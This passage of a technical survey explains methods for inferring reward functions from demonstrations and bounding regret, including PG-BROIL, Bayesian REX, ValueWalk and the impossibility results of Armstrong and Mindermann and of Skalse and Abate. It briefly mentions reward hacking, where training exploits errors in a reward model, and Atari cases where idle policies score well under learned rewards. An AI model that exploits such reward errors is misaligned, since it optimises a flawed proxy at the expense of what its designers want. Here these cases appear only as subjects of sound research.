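BROIL's linear program needs a finite number of states and known transition probabilities. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements with a method called PG-BROIL. The agent runs its policy, scores the same trajectories under every candidate reward, and adjusts the policy in small steps. Each candidate has a weight of λ in this adjustment, or λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if it is among those under which the policy currently does worst. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.95, these worst-case candidates get 21 times the weight of the others.

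In one simulation, a robot could reach its goal faster by crossing grey ground. Crossing gained 40 or 50 points with a combined probability of 0.7, gained nothing with a probability of 0.2, lost 40 points with a probability of 0.05 and lost 500 with a probability of 0.05. The average was a gain of 5 points, so with a high λ the robot drove straight across. With a low λ it took a longer path around almost all of the grey ground. But at λ = 0 the policy did worse than at λ = 0.2, both on average and in the worst cases. Javed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training that focused too heavily on the worst cases.

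They also tested agents that inferred candidate rewards from a few human preferences between recorded trajectories. With only three such preferences, a simulated robot learned to collect rubbish while avoiding a grey border. It picked up an average of 8.4 pieces per run, compared with 3.4 for the best of five other methods, and spent less time in the border than any of them. In the video game Boxing, PG-BROIL's average score was 23.9, while no other method scored above 1.7.

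These are the scores for the best value of λ, which was 0.8 for the rubbish task and 0.3 for Boxing. The researchers could find this value because they knew the true reward. A user who doesn't know the true reward can't choose λ this way and should expect smaller gains.

### A written reward as evidence

A person who writes down a reward function can also leave something out. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, much like a demonstration. They assume that the designer tested it in a particular training environment. A written reward is then probable to the extent that it leads to good behaviour there under the true reward:

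P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return of the behaviour it produces in training)

Suppose an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and never thinks of lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the written weight is no evidence of what the engineer wants, and the posterior for it stays wide. In simulations, robots that planned for the worst sampled rewards entered lava much less often than robots that took the written reward literally. But this caution applies to anything new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and suggest that it ask the designer about such cases.

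They also found that planning for the worst return requires a reference point. Adding a constant to every route's return doesn't affect the choice of an agent that maximises its average return, but if the constant differs between candidates, it can change which candidate is the worst. If we measure returns at B relative to the detour, the detour always scores 0 and the shortcut can score as low as −12, so a worst-case planner takes the detour. If we measure them relative to the shortcut, the detour can score as low as −6, so the planner takes the shortcut. In general, the planner chooses the reference route unless another route is better under every candidate.

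Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several references and found that the average behaviour in training worked best, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. Regret always uses the best policy under each candidate reward as its reference.

### Fresh samples for the final bound

An agent that has used sampled rewards to choose a cautious policy can't safely use the same samples to bound that policy's regret. The usual allowance for sampling error assumes that the samples are independent of the policy. If the agent searched for a policy that does well on those samples, the regrets computed from them will tend to be too low.

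Suppose an agent compares 50 policies using 100 independent samples and takes each policy's 99th smallest regret as its bound. For any one policy, there is a 3.7% chance that the bound is below the true 0.95 value at risk. If the errors were independent between policies, there would be an 85% chance that at least one of the 50 bounds is too low. An agent that picks the policy with the lowest bound is particularly likely to pick one whose bound is too low.

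The risk is greater for BROIL because it searches over all policies. In the machine test, Brown and colleagues used 2,000 samples and α = 0.99, so the worst-case average depended on 20 candidate rewards. A policy can do well on those 20 without doing well on the rest of the posterior's tail. The policy that Trinh and colleagues assess also depends on the samples, since it is optimal for the most probable reward among them. Its regret is therefore zero for that one sample, but this has little effect on the bound.

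The remedy is to settle on a policy first, then draw a new set of candidate rewards and calculate the bound from those alone. If the agent had chosen from a list of 50 policies, it could instead use one set both to choose the policy and to calculate the bound, by dividing the allowed error of 5% by 50. That set would need at least 135 independent samples instead of 59. This doesn't work if the search over policies is unlimited. If the bound from the new samples is too high and the agent adjusts its policy, it must draw another set.

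## Problems too large to solve for every candidate reward

Drawing another set of candidate rewards is quick on a small grid but can be impractically slow on larger problems. PolicyWalk, the standard sampler, has to solve a planning problem for every reward it proposes. Bajgar and colleagues found that it took 0.86 seconds per effective sample on a 9-cell grid and 246 seconds on a 144-cell grid. The effective sample count adjusts for correlation between samples. At the slower rate, the 59 independent samples needed to bound the 0.95 value at risk would take about four hours.

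In a video game, the agent also has to learn by trial and error what its actions do. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) estimate that a single sample for an Atari game takes more than 10 hours on a graphics card, so 100,000 samples would take over a century. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), draws 100,000 samples in about 5 minutes on a laptop.

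### Rankings instead of planning

Bayesian REX avoids planning by using more evidence. Besides the recorded trajectories, the agent receives rankings, each of which states that trajectory j is better than trajectory i. The likelihood of the rankings is

P(rankings | R) = ∏ exp(βR(τⱼ)) / (exp(βR(τᵢ)) + exp(βR(τⱼ)))

where R(τ) is the total reward along trajectory τ. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. To compute it, the agent only has to add up rewards along trajectories it already has.

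At A in the route example, a ranking and a demonstration provide the same evidence, because the probability of ranking the white route above the red one equals the probability that the expert takes the white route. In longer tasks they differ, because a demonstration is evidence about everything the expert could have done instead, including trajectories that nobody recorded. Computing its likelihood therefore requires planning, whereas the likelihood of a ranking depends only on the two recorded trajectories being compared.

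On 100 random 6 × 6 grids, where the standard method was still feasible, Brown and colleagues compared the average regret of the policies that the two methods learned:

| Evidence | Method | 2 trajectories | 10 trajectories | 30 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Standard | 0.044 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Random trajectories | Standard | 3.512 | 2.791 | 3.158 |
| Random trajectories with rankings | Bayesian REX | 1.779 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
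| Optimal demonstrations, ranked above random trajectories | Bayesian REX | 0.051 | 0.040 | 0.034 |

With ten or more ranked trajectories, random behaviour was as informative as optimal demonstrations. Without rankings, random behaviour was useless because the standard method assumes that demonstrations come from a nearly perfect expert. An agent that has only good demonstrations can generate random trajectories and rank them lower, but these rankings give little information about which good behaviour is best. The speed of Bayesian REX therefore depends on having someone who can tell better trajectories from worse ones.

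In the Atari experiments, that information came from the true reward. The agent received 12 trajectories from partly trained game-playing programs. The game scores, which the agent never saw, determined the ranking of all 66 pairs.

### Sampling only the last layer

Nobody has a list of the features that matter on an Atari screen, so Bayesian REX learns them. A neural network converts four successive frames into 64 numbers. It trains on several tasks at once: reconstructing the image and predicting the action between two frames, the time between two frames, the features of later frames, and which of two trajectories is ranked higher. Brown and colleagues then freeze every layer except the last, whose 64 weights w convert the features into a reward, R(s) = w · φ(s).

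The agent now has to run the recorded trajectories through the network only once. It stores the total of each feature along each trajectory, and for every proposed w it needs just one weighted sum per trajectory. To assess a policy, it runs the policy 100 times and averages the feature totals to estimate μ(π). If the matrix W has one sampled weight vector in each row, the policy's returns under all the samples are

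W μ(π)

The 5th percentile of these returns is a 95% lower bound on the policy's return. The sampler ran for 200,000 steps, and the agent discarded the first 5,000 and kept every 20th sample after that, leaving 9,750. The product then takes 624,000 multiplications.

Far fewer than 9,750 of these samples are independent. In most of the games, each proposal changed the weight vector by only about 4% of its length. Even if the sampler accepted every proposal, successive kept vectors would typically point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98. Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if the sampler explores the posterior quickly, the features are good and the rankings are accurate.

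### A bound on return, not on regret

The matrix product gives the policy's return, V^π(R), for every sampled reward, but not the best possible return, V*(R). Finding V*(R) would again take more than 10 hours of training per sample, so Brown and colleagues bound only the policy's return, not its regret.

For the detour from B, the lower bound would be −9 for any posterior, so it would contain no information about the detour's regret. The agent could bound its improvement over a baseline by subtracting the baseline's return from its own policy's return under each candidate reward. It could also compare its policy with the best of a list of known policies, but that gap isn't an upper bound on regret, because the list may omit a better policy.

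Users can't read the bounds as game scores either. In an earlier version of this work, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) note that the scale of the true reward is unknown and that the bounds are most useful for comparing policies.

### Policies that do nothing

Brown and colleagues tested the bounds on four policies from different stages of training on the true score, plus a policy that never acts. In the shooting game Beam Rider, the bounds ranked the four trained policies correctly. The table compares the best of these four with other policies in three games.

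| Game | Policy | Mean predicted return | 95% lower bound | True score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best of the four | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Beam Rider | Idle | 102.5 | −1557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |
| Seaquest | Best of the four | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 | 2,265 |
| Seaquest | Idle | 2471.6 | 842.5 | 0 | 99,994 |
| Breakout | Best of the four | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 | 1,021 |
| Breakout | Idle | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 7,000 |
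| Breakout | Trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 | 8,780 |

In Beam Rider, an agent that considered only mean return would have chosen to do nothing. The idle policy earned about 0.001 per step, compared with 0.019 for the best trained policy, but it survived until the emulator timed out after 99,994 steps. That length also multiplied the uncertainty in its return. Under some candidate rewards it earned slightly less than zero per step, which added up to a very low return, so the problem was visible in the lower bound.

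The lower bound failed in Seaquest. The idle policy scored nothing, but its bound was more than 30 times that of the best trained policy. Both policies earned about 0.025 per step on average, which suggests that the candidates mostly rewarded staying alive. Longer games usually had higher scores, so the rankings gave the agent little basis for distinguishing survival from scoring. A bound can reveal a mistake only if enough candidates disagree about it, and nearly all of them shared this one. After the researchers added one idle run of 3,000 steps and ranked it below the others, the idle policy's bound fell to −578.2.

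Run length also distorted a test with human players. In Space Invaders, a player who hid behind a barrier and scored 0 got a bound of 39.0, while one who shot at every other column of aliens and scored 315 got 25.9. When the researchers compared only the first 600 steps of each run, the order was correct, with 13.8 for the player who hid and 15.0 for the one who shot.

Comparing policies over the same number of steps did not remove every error. Over 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, a policy trained on the most probable reward scored 649 and had a bound of 38.1. A policy trained on the true score reached 2,135 but had a bound of 19.5. Training had favoured behaviour that the learned reward overrates. New samples of w would not correct this, because they would all use the same features.

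### A good policy outside the demonstrated range

The Breakout policy that scored 401 had by far the lowest bound in its game. The best demonstration scored only 32, and none reached the upper layers of bricks. Brown and colleagues suggest that the rankings could not rule out a reward for hitting only the lower layers. An agent that chose the policy with the highest bound would have scored 41 instead of 401.

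The researchers then ranked one run of this policy above the 12 demonstrations and one run of the idle policy below them. The successful policy's bound rose from −370.2 to 289.1, and the idle policy's fell from 1.0 to −13.5. A low bound can mean either that a policy is bad or that the demonstrations contain too little evidence about what it does. Rejecting every policy with a low bound keeps the agent close to what the demonstrators did, including their limitations. But Seaquest shows that a policy that does something new doesn't always get a low bound. In both games, the remedy was to show a person what the new policy does, which works only if the person can judge it.

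The features also mattered. In the 2019 version, the network learned its features from the rankings alone. The corresponding Breakout policy scored 420 and had a bound of 75.7, while the idle policy had a bound of −134.9. Brown and Niekum's bounds put these two policies in the right order without extra rankings, but they ranked policies poorly in some other games. The samples vary only the last layer, so they leave out uncertainty about which features the network should have learned.

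Other ways of estimating uncertainty had different weaknesses. An ensemble of five separately trained networks gave the idle policy the lowest bound in four of the five games, including Seaquest. But in Seaquest it also gave the best of the four trained policies a lower bound than the worst. Five networks are also too few to support a 95% bound. Even if they were independent draws from the posterior, there would be only a 23% chance that the lowest of their five returns was a valid 95% lower bound. Dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network, ranked the idle policy above all four trained policies in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest.

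### Sampling values instead of rewards

ValueWalk, the method of Bajgar and colleagues, keeps to ordinary demonstrations and reverses the calculation. Finding the action values for a given reward requires planning, but finding the reward for given action values takes one step:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

For example, if the detour is worth −9 at its start and −8 after its first cell, that cell's reward must be −1. The sampler proposes action values and uses them directly in the likelihood. It then derives the rewards from them to evaluate the prior, with a correction for the change of variables. It can also calculate how the posterior changes in every direction, so it can make large moves that it will probably accept.

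On the 144-cell grid, ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds per effective sample, about 320 times faster than PolicyWalk. Part of the speedup came from ValueWalk's better moves, since a version of PolicyWalk with the same kind of moves took 18 seconds.

This approach suits regret bounds better than Bayesian REX does. Each sample already contains the value of acting optimally, so the agent only has to subtract the assessed policy's return. On a small grid, that return is a weighted sum of the sampled rewards, and the agent computes the weights only once.

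Larger problems require approximations. With continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that estimates action values. If the agent has only recorded data, ValueWalk also replaces the average over possible next states with the state that actually followed. On three simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the method took between 2 and 19 hours.

### Variational approximations

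AVRIL, the older approximation that did badly in the calibration test described earlier, took 1 to 5 minutes on the same tasks. It uses variational inference, which finds the distribution in a simple family, here normal distributions, that best approximates the posterior. This replaces sampling with ordinary neural network training, but the approximate posterior can be much too narrow.

Bajgar and colleagues demonstrated this on a 3 × 3 grid with an obstacle worth −30 and a goal worth 10. AVRIL's distributions for some cells covered roughly a quarter of the range of the sampled posterior and gave both true values extremely low probability. This again happened because AVRIL relied on a single estimate of the action values. The method also did not use the layout of the grid, so it learned nothing about the obstacle, which the expert had avoided. A version that used the layout fixed this second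 problem.

A bound on regret can also be wrong if the posterior has the wrong shape, even when the range for each cell is right. Reaching the goal ended the task, so an expert might go there to collect a reward or to escape penalties elsewhere. The goal's reward could therefore be negative, but only if other cells had negative rewards too. Separate normal distributions for each cell cannot represent this dependence. A posterior that is too narrow is especially dangerous because it can make the upper bound on regret too low.

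### Large robot policies

Many large robot policies learn to predict actions without inferring a reward, but researchers can still estimate how unfamiliar a situation is to them. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with SmolVLA, a model that converts camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own position into movements. Some of their scores measure disagreement between two separately trained policies. Their new scores need only one policy, because they compare its internal representation of a situation with those of the training demonstrations.

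On ten simulated household tasks, the best new score had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the policy's success rate, compared with 0.75 for the best disagreement score and 0.82 for a plain count of each task's demonstrations. These differences are small compared with the variation between the three training runs, but nothing in them suggests that the more elaborate scores were better for judging tasks. At the start, seven of the ten tasks had no demonstrations and the policy almost always failed them, so a score only had to separate these new tasks from the rest to correlate well with success.

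The count is the same for every starting position within a task, so it can't be used to identify the difficult ones. The other scores were only slightly more useful for this. When the researchers used them to choose which starts to hand to a stronger policy, the best score gave 11% of the possible gain over a random choice. Much of the variation was noise, since repeated runs from the same start often had different outcomes. When the researchers altered the images and instructions within each task, the scores gave 40% to 46% of the possible gain, so they contain information that the count lacks.

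But unfamiliar situations are not always harmful. Some changes that the best score detected almost perfectly lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others caused complete failure. In the route example, such a score could flag B as new, but it could not bound the regret of either route because it would contain no evidence about r.

### Language models

Inferring a reward from a language model's answers can avoid the planning problem, because a whole answer can count as a single action. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses this to infer what a model's training rewarded. Its expert is a model trained to avoid toxic language. The paper pairs each of the expert's answers with the original model's answer to the same prompt and treats the expert's as preferred, so the evidence is a set of comparisons, as in Bayesian REX. It then fits a normal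 distribution over the weights of a linear reward.

The audit first checks whether the distribution narrows as data arrive, then flags prompts where the reward is uncertain, and finally retrains the original model on the average reward to see whether toxicity falls as much as it does with the true reward. None of these stages bounds regret. The measure of narrowing is the logarithm of the product of the weights' variances, which can fall even if an important weight remains unknown. For example, if two weights each have variance 1, reducing only one variance to 0.01 lowers the measure from 0 to −4.6.

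Bou and colleagues could add a limited form of regret bound with little extra computation. For a fixed list of possible answers, one matrix product gives each answer's reward under every sampled reward function. Subtracting the chosen answer's reward from the highest in the list gives the chosen answer's regret relative to that list. The bound would still depend on the distribution being wide enough, and a better answer might not be on the list.

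Related work has other aims. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) applies AVRIL to text, treating each word fragment as an action, to train better models. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) recovers a single reward estimate from a model's answers. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a reward function as code from an expert's trajectories. People can inspect the code, but it does not provide a probability distribution over rewards.

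Two papers from February 2026 represent uncertainty about rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* treats the final layer of a reward model as random, much as Bayesian REX does, but learns from human preferences. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* infers a distribution over the reward from a few examples in the model's input. Both aim to stop training from exploiting errors in the reward, not to bound regret from demonstrations.

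A regret bound does appear in work that uses expert labels. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, consider a language model that trains on the scores of an automated judge. Experts first score a sample of outputs, and the researchers use those scores to correct the judge. If R* is the true reward and R̂ the corrected one, then

regret ≤ ½ η · C · Var(R* − R̂)

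η is the training strength, and the variance is over the distribution from which the researchers draw outputs to label. C measures how well that distribution covers the outputs that a trained model might often produce. Regret includes a penalty for moving away from the original model.

To keep C small, the researchers label outputs that are rare now but could become common after training. In a simplified case, the judge overrates 1,000 different bad outputs that together make up 0.1% of the original model's output. About 20,000 labels chosen this way are enough to correct all the errors with 95% confidence. With 1.8 million labels on ordinary outputs instead, enough errors would probably remain for strong training to make nearly every output bad. The extra ranking of an idle run in Seaquest worked for the same reason, because it added a judgement about behaviour that the learned reward favoured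 but the demonstrations lacked.

The bound assumes that both the true reward and the corrected one lie within a chosen distance of the judge's scores. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that users typically can't verify this.

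## Assumptions about the expert, and what happens when they fail

In the route example, suppose r = 2. The better route from A then goes through the red cell and costs 3, but the expert mistakenly takes the route with 4 white cells. An agent that assumes a perfect expert rules out r = 2, so its bound on the detour's regret from B never exceeds 4 at any confidence level, although the true regret is 6. An agent that assumes β = 0.5 allows for such a mistake, and its bound rises to 6 at the 0.99 level.

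A bound on regret takes at least five things for granted:

- a behavioural model, including the options that the expert had and knew about
- a value of β, or some way to estimate it
- a prior that gives the true reward a reasonable probability
- features that can express the true reward
- the dynamics and discount factor on which the expert's choices were based

Demonstrations can contradict some of these assumptions, but they cannot replace all of them.

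### When the expert's way of planning is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what an agent can infer without any behavioural model. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. A planner and a reward fit the person if the planner turns that reward into the person's policy. The agent knows this policy exactly, so the argument does not depend on limited data.

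Every reward then fits every policy. To see this, take any reward and pair it with a planner that ignores its input and always produces the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call their own proof trivial, and they give three extreme pairs that fit any person at all:

- The person has no preferences, and the planner produces the observed policy regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
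- The person gets −1 for doing what they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The person's behaviour is perfect in the first two cases and as bad as possible in the third.

Reversing both the reward and the planner also leaves behaviour unchanged. An expert who takes the white route from A may be rational and lose 1 point for each white cell and 20 for each red one. The same choice fits an expert who gains those points instead and always picks the worst route. If the agent believed the second explanation, it would take the shortcut from B to gain 21 points. Under the first explanation, the shortcut has a regret of 12.

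Armstrong and Mindermann give a more natural example from poker. Alice has a strong hand and decides to call. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confident play that his hand is stronger. The two rewards are exact opposites here, and either one explains the call.

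Watching the expert in other environments can remove some of the ambiguity that remains when the behavioural model is known. It doesn't help here, because the reversed pair predicts the same behaviour as the original in every environment.

### At least half of the maximum regret

In 2017, Everitt and colleagues proved a lower bound on worst-case regret for agents with a corrupted reward signal. If each state and action could have any reward between −1 and 1, then every policy has, under some reward function, at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

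The reason is short. Let M be the largest possible regret, and suppose it occurs when an agent follows policy π₁ under reward R, for which π₂ is the best policy. Under −R, π₁ is better than π₂ by the same amount M. For any other policy π,

regret(π, R) + regret(π, −R) ≥ [V^π₂(R) − V^π(R)] + [V^π(R) − V^π₁(R)] = M

so at least one of the two regrets is M/2 or more.

At B, suppose the weights on white and red cells can each range from −1 to 1. The largest possible regret is 20, which an agent incurs by taking the long way when white cells have weight −1 and red cells have weight 1. Without assumptions about the expert, no policy can guarantee regret below 10. The agent can guarantee 10 by tossing a coin between the shortcut and the long way, though this is an absurd way to choose a route. The detour's regret could be as high as 11.

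This is a worst case, and such a loss isn't necessarily likely. But the agent can't call it unlikely without probabilities for planners as well as for rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the likelihood of the observed behaviour is undefined without these probabilities.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

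A short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns the simplest pair that fits into the observed policy, and a few more instructions turn that policy into any of the three extreme pairs. The extreme pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. Reversing the signs of a planner and a reward also takes only a short instruction, so a sensible explanation and its reverse have similar complexity.

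Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation of behaviour is much more complex than the extreme ones, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A full explanation of their behaviour would have to include how strong this effect was and why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about. In another study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

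Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't rule out the extreme pairs. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone or the planner alone doesn't either, because each extreme pair has a trivial reward or a trivial planner. Requiring the reward and planner to be about equally complex would exclude these three pairs, but other pairs could divide the complexity in whatever proportion is required.

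The two halves of the argument differ in strength. "Similar complexity" means within a fixed number of bits, and a simplicity prior typically halves a pair's probability for each extra bit. If reversing the signs took 10 extra bits, the original pair would be 1,024 times as probable as its reverse. However, the sensible version is not guaranteed to be shorter, and the lengths depend on the programming language. The claim that sensible explanations are far more complex than the extreme ones would be a more serious problem, but Armstrong and Mindermann state it as a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments.

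### What a reasonable assumption achieves

One could object that nobody seriously believes in an expert who always picks the worst route. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions define what counts as acting well. They hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, will be sufficient.

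This is a reasonable approach, and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning already uses it. The Boltzmann rule makes better actions more probable, so it excludes the reversed expert from the start. But using it means accepting the main point, that part of the conclusion comes from the designer. No demonstration can test the assumption that the expert is trying to do well, since a reversed expert would have given the same demonstrations. If two designers disagree about whether a certain habit is a preference or a mistake, they can compute different bounds from the same data, with no way to tell from the data which is right.

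In practice, designers usually have a roughly correct model of the expert's behaviour and need to know how much its errors matter. They rarely have to choose between a rational expert and a reversed one.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) defines when an error in the assumed model of the expert is tolerable. An agent assumes one behavioural model while the expert follows another, and the agent finds a reward that explains the expert's policy under the assumed model. The error is tolerable if every reward found this way is equivalent to the true one. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

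Their later work gives these answers, for unlimited data and rewards that can take any form:

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational expert | Any, if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum-causal-entropy expert | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

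The entry for best policies in the Boltzmann row is encouraging because it needs only a weak assumption about people. The expert's mistakes can follow almost any pattern, as long as the best action in each state is also the most frequent. But even a maximum-causal-entropy expert can violate this condition. Such an expert takes into account that it may make mistakes later, so it may usually choose a direct train over a slightly faster journey with several connections. Skalse and Abate consider this a plausible picture of a person with limited ability to plan.

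A wrong β is harmless in this setting because doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward. Suppose r = 10 and the expert has β = 0.5. The expert takes the white route from A 97% of the time and the detour from B 73%, so the log odds are 3.5 and 1. An agent that wrongly assumes β = 1 can explain both figures with a penalty of 0.5 for white cells and 5 for red ones. The red penalty is still 10 times the white one, so the agent still ranks the routes correctly.

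Methods for bounding regret usually remove this freedom by fixing the scale of the reward. If the agent assumes β = 1 and also fixes the white penalty at 1, the choices at A imply r = 6.5 and those at B imply r = 9. Both values are wrong, and no single value fits the choices at both A and B. Brown and Niekum's rule that the absolute weights sum to 1 has the same effect. The result also applies to unlimited data, whereas a bound from a few demonstrations depends on how much evidence the agent assumes each choice provides.

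The tolerance for other kinds of mistake is also fragile. Consider an expert who picks a route at random 20% of the time and otherwise takes the best one. For any r above 3, this expert takes the white route from A 90% of the time. An agent that assumes β = 0.5 solves 0.5(r − 3) = ln 9 and gets r = 7.4. It then takes the shortcut from B, with a regret of 2 if the true r is 10 and 12 if it is 20. More demonstrations from A would only make the agent more certain that r is 7.4.

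The theorem avoids this outcome by assuming that the agent sees the expert's policy everywhere and can choose any reward. An agent that could assign a separate reward to each route would correctly identify the white route as best from A and, when r = 10, the detour as best from B. But it would estimate the loss from a wrong choice as 4.4 in both places, when the true losses are 7 and 2. The agent can therefore identify the best policy and still misestimate the regret of every other policy, which a regret bound depends on.

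### Very small errors

Under the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models, a tiny error in the predicted behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a tiny error in behaviour is guaranteed to cause only a small error in the reward exactly when very different rewards always produce noticeably different behaviour. They also prove that no continuous behavioural model has this property, and both of these models are continuous.

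The counterexamples involve an expert who is nearly indifferent between routes. With β = 0.5 and penalties of 0.001 for white cells and 0.01 for red ones, the expert takes the white route from A 50.09% of the time. With the opposite rewards, it would do so 49.91% of the time. A change of less than 0.2 percentage points would therefore make the agent infer the reverse of the truth.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that rewards so close to zero are unlikely, but their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, extends the theorem to rewards of a fixed overall size. The problem remains because potential shaping can make up almost all of a large reward, leaving the part that affects choices as small as before.

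The practical danger to a user depends on whether the expert has clear preferences in the situations that matter. If an expert takes the white route 97% of the time, a small modelling error will not reverse the conclusion that the expert prefers it.

### Wrong dynamics and wrong discounting

An agent also has to assume what the expert believed about the consequences of each action (the dynamics) and how much the expert valued later rewards (the discount factor). Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards as 0 if they rank policies identically, about 0.5 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they rank policies in opposite order. They show that if either assumption is even slightly wrong, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. They describe the result for discounting as surprising, because researchers often choose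 a discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and published estimates of how people discount vary widely. Many studies also find that people discount hyperbolically, so no single factor describes them.

The route example shows a milder effect. Suppose the agent assumes no discounting, but for the expert each cell counts 80% as much as the one before. From B, the detour then costs the expert 4.33 instead of 9, and the shortcut, whose second cell is red, costs 1 + 0.8r. The expert prefers the detour whenever r is above 4.2. If r is 5, the expert takes the detour, and the agent concludes that r is at least 8. The agent is then certain that the detour has no regret, although its regret without discounting is 3.

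If each cell instead counts 95% as much as the one before, the expert switches to the detour at r = 6.7. The agent still concludes that r is at least 8, but its regret is now at most 1.3. Here the harm shrinks with the error, because r is the only unknown. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid their worst cases, but the designer would have to know that the true reward is still one of the rewards allowed.

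### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they too begin with a negative result. Their agent picks the reward parameters that make the recorded actions most probable under its model of the expert, rather than computing a posterior. They measure the error in that model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the predicted and actual action probabilities match and grows as they move further apart.

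Their first theorem covers tasks with continuous actions. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, some expert behaves as closely to the model as we like but has reward parameters far from those the agent infers. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers earn more. The expert behaves as assumed, except that when θ is below 0.001, actions in a tiny interval around the recorded one become a billion times more probable. If that interval has a width of 10⁻¹², it contains about 0.1% of the probability, and the KL divergence between the expert and the model is about 0.02. After seeing the action 0.9, the agent infers a θ close to 1, although a θ close to 0 best explains the action given how the expert actually behaves.

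Hong and colleagues consider such an expert implausible because the bias applies to exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. Their second theorem excludes it by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that as a reward parameter increases, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should not make that person switch to vanilla. The assumption also sets a minimum, c, on how sharply the log-probability of each action curves as the parameters change. Then

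average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The bound on the squared error is linear in the divergence, so reducing the divergence by a factor of 100 reduces the bound on the error itself by only a factor of 10.

The constant c matters as much as the shape. For a choice at A with β = 0.5, the log-probability hardly curves when r is large, because the expert already takes the white route nearly every time. At r = 20, c is about 0.00005 and 2/c is about 39,000. A divergence of 0.01 would then allow a squared error of 390. But if r lies between 2 and 20, the squared error can't exceed 324 anyway, so the theorem gives no information about r.

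Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two common biases, a false belief about the dynamics and a tendency to overvalue the near future. These bounds are linear in the size of the bias, but they are loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, if the expert's transition probabilities are off by 0.01, the bound allows a divergence of up to 10. At that divergence, a typical action would be thousands of times less probable under the model than in reality.

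### From reward error to regret

A small error in the reward parameters is not yet a small regret. Suppose an agent follows the best policy π for its estimated weights ŵ, while the true weights are w and the truly best policy is π*. Since π* cannot beat π under ŵ,

regret ≤ (w − ŵ) · (μ(π*) − μ(π))

The error in the weights is multiplied by the difference in feature counts. At B, the routes differ by at most one red cell, so an error of 1 in r can cause a loss of at most 1. In another building, where one route crosses 50 red cells and another crosses none, the same error could cause a loss of 50. Hong and colleagues decline to bound performance because some environments amplify small disagreements between rewards in this way.

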